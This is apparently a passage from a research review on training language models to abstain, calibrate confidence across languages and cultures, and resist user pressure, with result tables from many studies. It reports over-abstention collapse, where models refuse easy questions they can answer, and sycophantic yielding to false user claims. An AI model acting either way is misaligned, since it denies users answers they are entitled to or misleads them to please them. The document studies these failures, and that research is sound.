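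The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 1 point and when it loses 3. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 75%.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
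| Three fixed rewards | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL gets more questions right than the fixed rewards do, but also more wrong, so which is better depends on how serious an error is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed rewards score higher even when a wrong answer loses only 1 point (6.8 versus 2.1), although that model abstains on 83% of questions. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because their reliability score, taken from an earlier study, gives more weight to answering.

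One right answer in a group is also weak evidence of knowledge. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of eight will be right 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). When that happens, KARL treats abstaining as no better than a wrong answer. This may encourage guessing about subjects that a model half knows, where theory and some experiments suggest confabulation may already be most common.

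A model that learns to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer can also start saying it to questions it can. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen model on a mix of hard questions it could not answer and easy ones it could. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 new easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

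Raising the penalty for errors does not give reliable control either. If seven of eight answers are abstentions and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. The effective threshold for answering therefore returns to 50% as answers become rare, whatever threshold the developer intended.

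Che and colleagues recommend that a model answer every question during training and report its confidence *c* in each answer. The report earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an honest report scores best on average. Right answers earn an additional reward. Developers apply a confidence threshold only when people use the model. They can change that threshold later, whereas a model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers generally has to be retrained whenever the penalty changes, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out.

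### How much an abstention should earn

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) set the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward *r* for abstaining. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only if *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

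| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern follows from the break-even rule. When abstaining earned −0.5, even a random guess among four options would score as well on average, and neither model abstained. Granite initially got 47% of the questions right, so when abstaining earned 0, it would have scored better by declining everything than by answering everything. Qwen initially got 67.5% right, so answering everything still scored better than declining everything when abstaining earned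 0.3. Che and colleagues' theory predicts collapse only when declining everything scores better than answering everything.

The same reward for "I don't know" could therefore affect a model's answers about two cultures as differently as it affected these two models. If a model gets 70% of questions right about one culture and 30% about another, a reward of 0 favours answering about the first and saying "I don't know" about the second, unless the model can tell which of its answers are right.

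In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the incentive to abstain for each question. They calculate the advantages with the three fixed rewards, then add 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of abstaining, where *p* is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. In the festival example, *p* is 0, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. If all six attempts had been right, it would have fallen from −1.73 to −2.73.

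TIAR's gain over TruthRL is too small to be convincing. TIAR had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets, from a single training run. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance 36% of the time. Neither method stopped Llama 3.1 8B from answering questions with false premises. On one set of these questions, both trained versions abstained on only 46.7% of those they should have declined.

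A separate program that decides which answers to show may work better than retraining the model. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Retraining the model with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. On trivia questions, a filter based on the model's own confidence answered 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A trained selector answered 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. Right answers therefore rose from about 16 to 26 per 100 questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5. On Natural Questions, however, the same selector scored worse than abstaining every time. A selector trained on popular trivia might do no better on questions about village customs.

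### Unequal silence

None of these experiments compares cultures, and their question sets are almost entirely in English. Terven and colleagues describe their task as English, and the other groups used standard sets, which are also in English. The medical set comes closest to an exception because it draws on entrance exams in India, but its questions are in English and about medicine. We can therefore only infer how such training would affect answers about thinly documented cultures.

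In an invented example, a well-calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds 50%. It receives 100 questions about each of two cultures:

| | Well documented | Thinly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 90 | 20 |
| Right | 81 | 16 |
| Wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Declined | 10 | 80 |
| Declined, but would have been right | 3 | 8 |
| Declined, and would have been wrong | 7 | 72 |

The model applies the same standard to every question, but it answers nine in ten questions about the better-documented culture and only two in ten about the thinly documented one. People who ask about the thinly documented culture get fewer false answers, but also far fewer correct ones.

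Researchers in algorithmic fairness have described this problem in other settings. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing disparities because uncertainty is concentrated in underrepresented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces this uncertainty to small samples, which lower a model's confidence about small groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for keeping every group's error rate below the same limit, but acknowledges that the model may still answer some groups less often. It advises developers to monitor each group's answer rate as well as its error rate.

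Lowering the threshold for the thinly documented culture would equalise the number of answers, but users asking about that culture would still be served worse. To answer 90 questions about it, the model would have to attempt 70 more, and it would get about 7 right and 63 wrong. Few users could check the 63, and some might end up on web pages that later models learn from. Declining to answer is better, but it is still a loss, especially for people who have nowhere else to look, and only better sources can remove it.

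Declining is harder to defend when a model can give the right answer but its confidence doesn't reflect that. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in African languages than in English, at least in open models of moderate size, so a single confidence threshold for all languages would withhold more correct answers in African languages. A developer can detect this by having the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

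The example also assumes that the model follows the threshold, but many models don't. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model's abstentions depend on its chance of being right.

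### Graded answers

A model that is unsure of the day someone was born but sure of the year can give just the year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to do this for dates and places of birth and death. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported as the training target. If the answers did not agree even on a coarse value, such as the century or continent, the target was "I don't know".

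Their scoring gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for an abstention and up to 1 for a right one, depending on how far it narrows down the possibilities:

value of a right answer = log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / finest range)

For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the finest range is one day. A correct day earns 1 point, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18, while a wrong answer loses 1 point. If a model is 30% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year, giving the day scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and giving the year scores 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46. Abstaining scores 0, so the year is the best answer.

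Training improved the average score for dates in all four models. In at least some tests of the three smaller models, it also beat the simpler policy of cutting every answer to the same level of detail. But the questions were about 1,640 people whom Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, so the models had plenty of text to learn from. Agreement between samples also doesn't prove that an answer is correct, since a model that has learned a traveller's mistake will repeat it consistently.

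Questions about customs need a broader graded answer that separates what the model knows, what is uncertain and who would know. For the harvest songs, a model could say that it knows no titles from the valley, but that the grandmother's memory is good reason to think there were songs. It could add that it cannot tell whether people there also sang songs from neighbouring valleys, and that older residents or a regional folk archive might know. Because models can also invent archives, a model should name a particular one only if it can verify that the archive exists.

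None of the training experiments above rewards an answer like this. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture partial answers or clarifying questions, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too coarse for longer replies. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points to scoring each claim separately as a way to measure such answers, because a refusal rate for whole answers cannot show whether a partial answer kept the useful information.

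## Training experiments: other languages and resistance to pressure

The experiments that reward models for saying "I don't know" use almost only English questions, and none includes a user who disputes the answer. A model trained that way might still invent a festival date when asked in Lao, or say it doesn't know and then invent one when the user insists. Researchers have worked on both problems, mostly in separate experiments.

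### Feedback in related languages

Methods that help a model abstain in English often fail in other languages. One such method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* that the open model Aya-13B gave usable numbers in well-resourced languages, but gave almost every question the same number in low-resource ones.

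Their alternative has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It comments on whether the answer is correct, in three languages related to the question's language.
3. It reads the comments and abstains if it now judges the answer false.

Despite the title, this method uses prompting and doesn't change the model's weights. The measure is abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either keeps a right answer or withholds a wrong one. The reported gain of up to 9.2% for low-resource languages is relative. It matches GPT-4's results on translated exam questions, where the best earlier method averaged about 62.1% and the new one 67.8%, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. A score of 67.8% is modest, because a model that gets a third of its answers right would score 67% by abstaining on everything.

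Abstention decisions differ too much between languages for a developer to make them in English and apply them to every language. At least two languages shared 74.5% of the abstentions in a group of three related languages, compared with 48.1% in a group of three unrelated ones. Choosing comment languages by cultural region instead of linguistic similarity raised abstention accuracy in low-resource languages from 44% to 53% in one comparison. But the questions were translated from English, and the gap between high- and low-resource languages was often largest on topics such as American history, so the study provides little evidence about questions on local customs.

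The comments can be wrong. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, sample the model's verdict several times with and without the comments, and use them only if they shift the verdict enough. This raised GPT-4o's average over eight languages from 72.5% to 73.8% on exam questions and from 73.0% to 75.4% on common-sense ones. But the rule measures how much a comment influences the model, so a wrong but persuasive comment can still be used.

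*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses agreement between a model's answers in different languages to decide when it should abstain. The paper reports accuracy improvements of 71.2% for Bengali and 15.5% for English, with results varying by model. Agreement is a poor test for facts that appear in only one language. If a model has learned the name of a Bengali weavers' towel only from Bengali texts, its answers in other languages will count against the correct one.

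### Refusal training in Southeast Asian languages

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SeaLLMs 3*, did train the model itself. They adapted Qwen2 to 12 languages used in Southeast Asia, and their fine-tuning examples included refusals of questions about things that do not exist. They tested it on SeaRefuse, the set of questions about real and invented things that Xiao and colleagues later used for probes. The score combines two kinds of error:

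F1 = 2 × correct refusals / (2 × correct refusals + wrong refusals + missed refusals)

These are the scores, out of 100, on the version whose invented questions linguists had edited:

| | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 66.7 | 42.8 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat | 80.4 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 89.7 |

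Some of the zeros in Llama's row may come from the scoring, so the row does not prove that refusal learned in English fails to carry over to other languages. The scoring program searched each reply for refusal phrases that linguists had listed for the question's language. If Llama refused a Thai question in English, the program could have missed it.

The gains over Qwen2 are large, and refusing questions indiscriminately cannot explain them. A model that refused every question would score 66.7 if half the questions were about invented things. On a second version of the test, in which GPT-4o wrote the questions about invented things, the trained model scored between 61.6 and 78.2, above Qwen2 in every language. The real questions came from public sets of factual questions, so the test does not measure how often the model refuses a question about a real but little-known festival.

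It also covers only five of the 12 languages, leaving out Burmese, Khmer and Lao. *SeaLLMs* (2023), the paper on the first version, reported considerable hallucination in Burmese and Lao, so the untested languages include some where refusal matters most.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that training models to refuse harmful requests using only English examples did not make them reliably safe in other European languages. Multilingual examples could improve safety without lowering general knowledge scores. This also supports training abstention in several languages, but only indirectly, because a model's ability to recognise a harmful request is different from its ability to recognise that it doesn't know an answer.

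### Teaching the missing facts

The other remedy is to reduce the number of questions the model has to abstain on. In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught two small models about Singaporean culture in English, then asked them 500 questions in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Ordinary fine-tuning on the English material hardly helped in the other languages, so they added two techniques.

The first brings the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation closer together. For an English sentence *E* and its Tamil translation *T*, training reduces

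loss = −log [exp(sim(*E*, *T*)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*E*, *T*ⱼ)/τ)]

where sim is similarity, the sum covers all the Tamil sentences in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. With τ = 0.1 and two Tamil sentences, similarities of 0.8 for the translation and 0.6 for the other sentence give a loss of 0.13. If both are 0.6, the loss is 0.69. The full method does the same from Tamil to English, first with sentences and then with paragraphs.

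The second addition teaches the model to reason and answer in English before replying in the user's language. Language experts then checked the replies. These are the shares of Gemma-7B's replies that were complete and free of errors:

| Training | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in English only | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| The same, with retrieved passages | 53% | 50% | 30% |
| Reasoning in English first | 48% | 55% | 38% |
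| Reasoning in English and aligned languages | 71% | 66% | 60% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly, reaching 74%, 63% and 55%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B, without this training, scored 85% in English but only 24% in Tamil, so it evidently had many of the facts but could not state them in Tamil.

Some of the remaining failures are omissions rather than confabulations. One reply correctly described "kampong spirit", the community feeling of traditional villages, but failed because it left out the origins. A reply of "I don't know" would also fail. In Chinese and Malay, the full method left mainly small errors, such as wrong years and road names, which are the kind of arbitrary facts that theory predicts models will get wrong. In Tamil, over 90% of the hallucinated replies were initially unrelated to the question, and the errors that remained after the full method were fewer but more varied.

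This approach transfers knowledge from English to other languages, which suits Singapore because so much has been written about it in English. It can't supply songs that nobody has written down. Reasoning in English may even make answers worse where the local language has better records, since models answering questions about Bengal replaced local details with generic ones more often in English than in Bangla.

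### Why correct answers made models easier to mislead

More knowledge does not by itself protect a model from a user's false claim. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their three models in two ways on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries and kept eight other countries for testing. In the first version, each prompt named the country, and the target answer was a correct one written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The second version added prompts that also stated a value, a true norm, or a false norm. When the norm was false, the target answer corrected it before giving advice.

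The table gives the share of answers that matched the documented custom, for new scenarios from the 67 countries:

| | Country only | With a true norm | With a false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama, correct answers only | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama, corrections added | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, before | 63.9% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma, correct answers only | 73.9% | 99.8% | 4.0% |
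| Gemma, corrections added | 71.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, before | 73.7% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen, correct answers only | 78.2% | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen, corrections added | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

Training on correct answers alone improved the models' knowledge but also made them easier to mislead. In the two norm columns, the models followed true norms almost every time and resisted false ones less, which suggests that they had become more likely to accept whatever the prompt stated. No training example included a prompt that was wrong, so the models weren't taught to use their knowledge to reject one. It is less clear why they became more likely to accept stated norms, since the training prompts contained none. They may have learned to give direct advice that fits the prompt instead of weighing alternatives.

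The corrections worked nearly as well in the eight countries left out of the training, where the models resisted false norms in 86% to 93% of cases. The models had therefore learned a way of treating claims that carried over to new countries, as well as facts about particular ones. After training, an internal signal separated false norms from true ones with scores of 94 to 98, up from 67 to 85 (50 is chance). Erasing a false norm from a model's internal record also changed its preference between the two answers about half as much as before, or less, so stated norms had less influence on the models.

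The resistance figures still overstate the models' knowledge. All three models scored 15 to 16 percentage points higher with a false norm than with no norm. A false norm in this test is always the opposite of the documented one, so a model that identifies it as false can reverse it to get the right answer. DeepSeek wrote the false norms, and the models could also have learned to recognize them by their wording, if it is distinctive. Neither shortcut would help with an invented festival, because recognizing that a date is wrong does not supply the right one.

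### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

A model can also resist false claims by ignoring everything the user says. *Pressure, What Pressure?* tries to prevent this with separate rewards. It sets two conditions for a model that is not sycophantic:

- **Pressure independence:** with the same evidence, the answer stays the same whether or not the user applies pressure.
- **Evidence responsiveness:** with opposite evidence, the answer changes, whatever the pressure.

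The training data consist of 800 groups from mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two passages that support opposite answers. The user pushes for the same answer at all three levels of pressure, so only one of the passages supports the user. Before training, the model answers from each passage without pressure, and these answers serve as reference points.

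A second model estimates the probability that a new answer agrees with the reference answer, contradicts it, or does neither. The example below uses invented probabilities for a prompt in which the evidence opposes the user:

| Answer | Agrees | Contradicts | Pressure resistance | Use of evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gives way to the user | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
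| Stays vague | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The reward is a weighted sum of five terms. The pressure resistance term is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, so a vague answer scores almost as well as a good one. The evidence term is the probability of agreement. The position term is agreement minus contradiction, and applies only when the evidence opposes the user. A fourth term penalises hedging and agreement with the user's opinion, and a fifth gives extra weight to correctness on factual questions. When the researchers removed the pressure term for Llama 3.1 8B, its drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Removing the position term mainly reduced the difference between its answers to opposite evidence, from 0.42 to 0.24.

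Training helped models resist some kinds of pressure that it had not included. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer, five models gave in 69–80% of the time before training and 53–64% after. On the researchers' own test, the models already kept their position in about 95% of cases before training, which raised that rate by an average of only 1 to 2 percentage points. The results need some caution because the paper prints identical post-training figures for Llama 3.1 on factual and opinion questions.

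Training did not reduce sycophancy on tasks that require the model to challenge a premise. A model has to do this when someone asks for the date of a festival that does not exist.

In its present form, the reward is also unsuitable for topics the model knows little about. It uses the model's own answer without pressure as the reference, and that answer may be false. If the model invents a date when first asked, the pressure term rewards it for defending that date. The penalty for hedging could also discourage the model from saying "I'm not sure", even when that is the best answer.

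### Contradicting people who are right

The main drawback of training a model to resist pressure is that it may correct someone who is describing a real custom. In Arif and colleagues' experiment, training with added corrections lowered the share of matching answers by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with the original models when users' claims were true. Some of the answers that didn't match were partly right and did not contradict the user.

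Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often users are wrong. If *f* is the share of stated customs that are false, the training increases the total number of matching answers only when

*f* > loss under true norms / (loss under true norms + gain under false norms)

For Gemma in the table, this is 5.0 / (5.0 + 70.8), or 6.6%. Across the three models and both sets of countries, the break-even share of false claims is between about 7% and 12%. The share may well be higher when a model reads unreliable travel websites. It may be lower when people describe customs they grew up with, and for them the training could do more harm than good. The calculation also treats both errors as equally bad, although being told that your own family's custom is false may be worse than having the model agree with a false claim.

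The loss could be larger for customs with little documentation. Every true norm in the test comes from a published guide, so the models may have seen it in training. A model may mistake a real custom for an error if the custom is missing from its training data. Refusal training has a similar drawback. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of fitting fine-tuning data to a model's knowledge. The variant that best refused unanswerable questions, including ones about made-up concepts, also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its refusals were of questions it should have answered.

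Pressure is also harder to distinguish from evidence when the subject is customs rather than medicine. *Pressure, What Pressure?* treats a user who explains how a drug works as supplying evidence, and one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as applying pressure. A user who says "I grew up in the valley" to support a claim about a local custom is doing both, so a model that learned to disregard such statements might lose the only available evidence about an unwritten tradition.

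### An illustrative training set

The following set is an untested illustration that uses two practices from a fictional valley. In the example, testers invented the Lantern Threshing, and residents confirmed that they know of no such practice. The Bell Walk is real, but the model has seen only one short notice about it, which places it in May.

| Case | What the user does | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
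| Invented practice | Asks when people hold the Lantern Threshing | Says that it has no information about a practice by that name. Gives no date, and does not say that the practice doesn't exist. |
| Real but rare practice | Asks for the day of the Bell Walk | Says that it takes place in May, as far as it can tell, and that it does not know the day. |
| Insistence without evidence | Repeats that the Lantern Threshing exists and demands the date | Accepts that it may exist under that name locally, but still gives no date. |
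| New evidence | Says that they walked in the Bell Walk every year, always on the second Sunday in May | Accepts the date as the user's account and uses it. Adds no origin, songs or costumes of its own. |

The first target doesn't deny that the practice exists, although the testers know it is invented. The model lacks this information, so rewarding denials would teach it to deny real customs with unfamiliar names. Three-reward training would need a small change for the same reason. It should score "there is no such practice" as a wrong answer when the practice is real, not as an abstention.

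Each kind of message should appear with both practices. If users in the training set insisted only on invented things, the model could learn that insistence means the user is wrong. When a user insists on the exact day of the Bell Walk, the model should repeat its earlier answer that the walk is in May and the day is unknown. When a user describes the Lantern Threshing in detail, the model should attribute the details to the user, because it has no grounds for calling the account false.

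Another pair should cover claims that conflict with good documentation. If a user cites a guide saying that Indonesians open presents immediately, the model should point out the conflict and give the documented custom. If the user says their own family in Indonesia does so, the model should accept that, since a national norm does not describe every family.

Developers would need versions in several languages and a test that covers practices from other places. In that test, they should count invented details and false denials separately.
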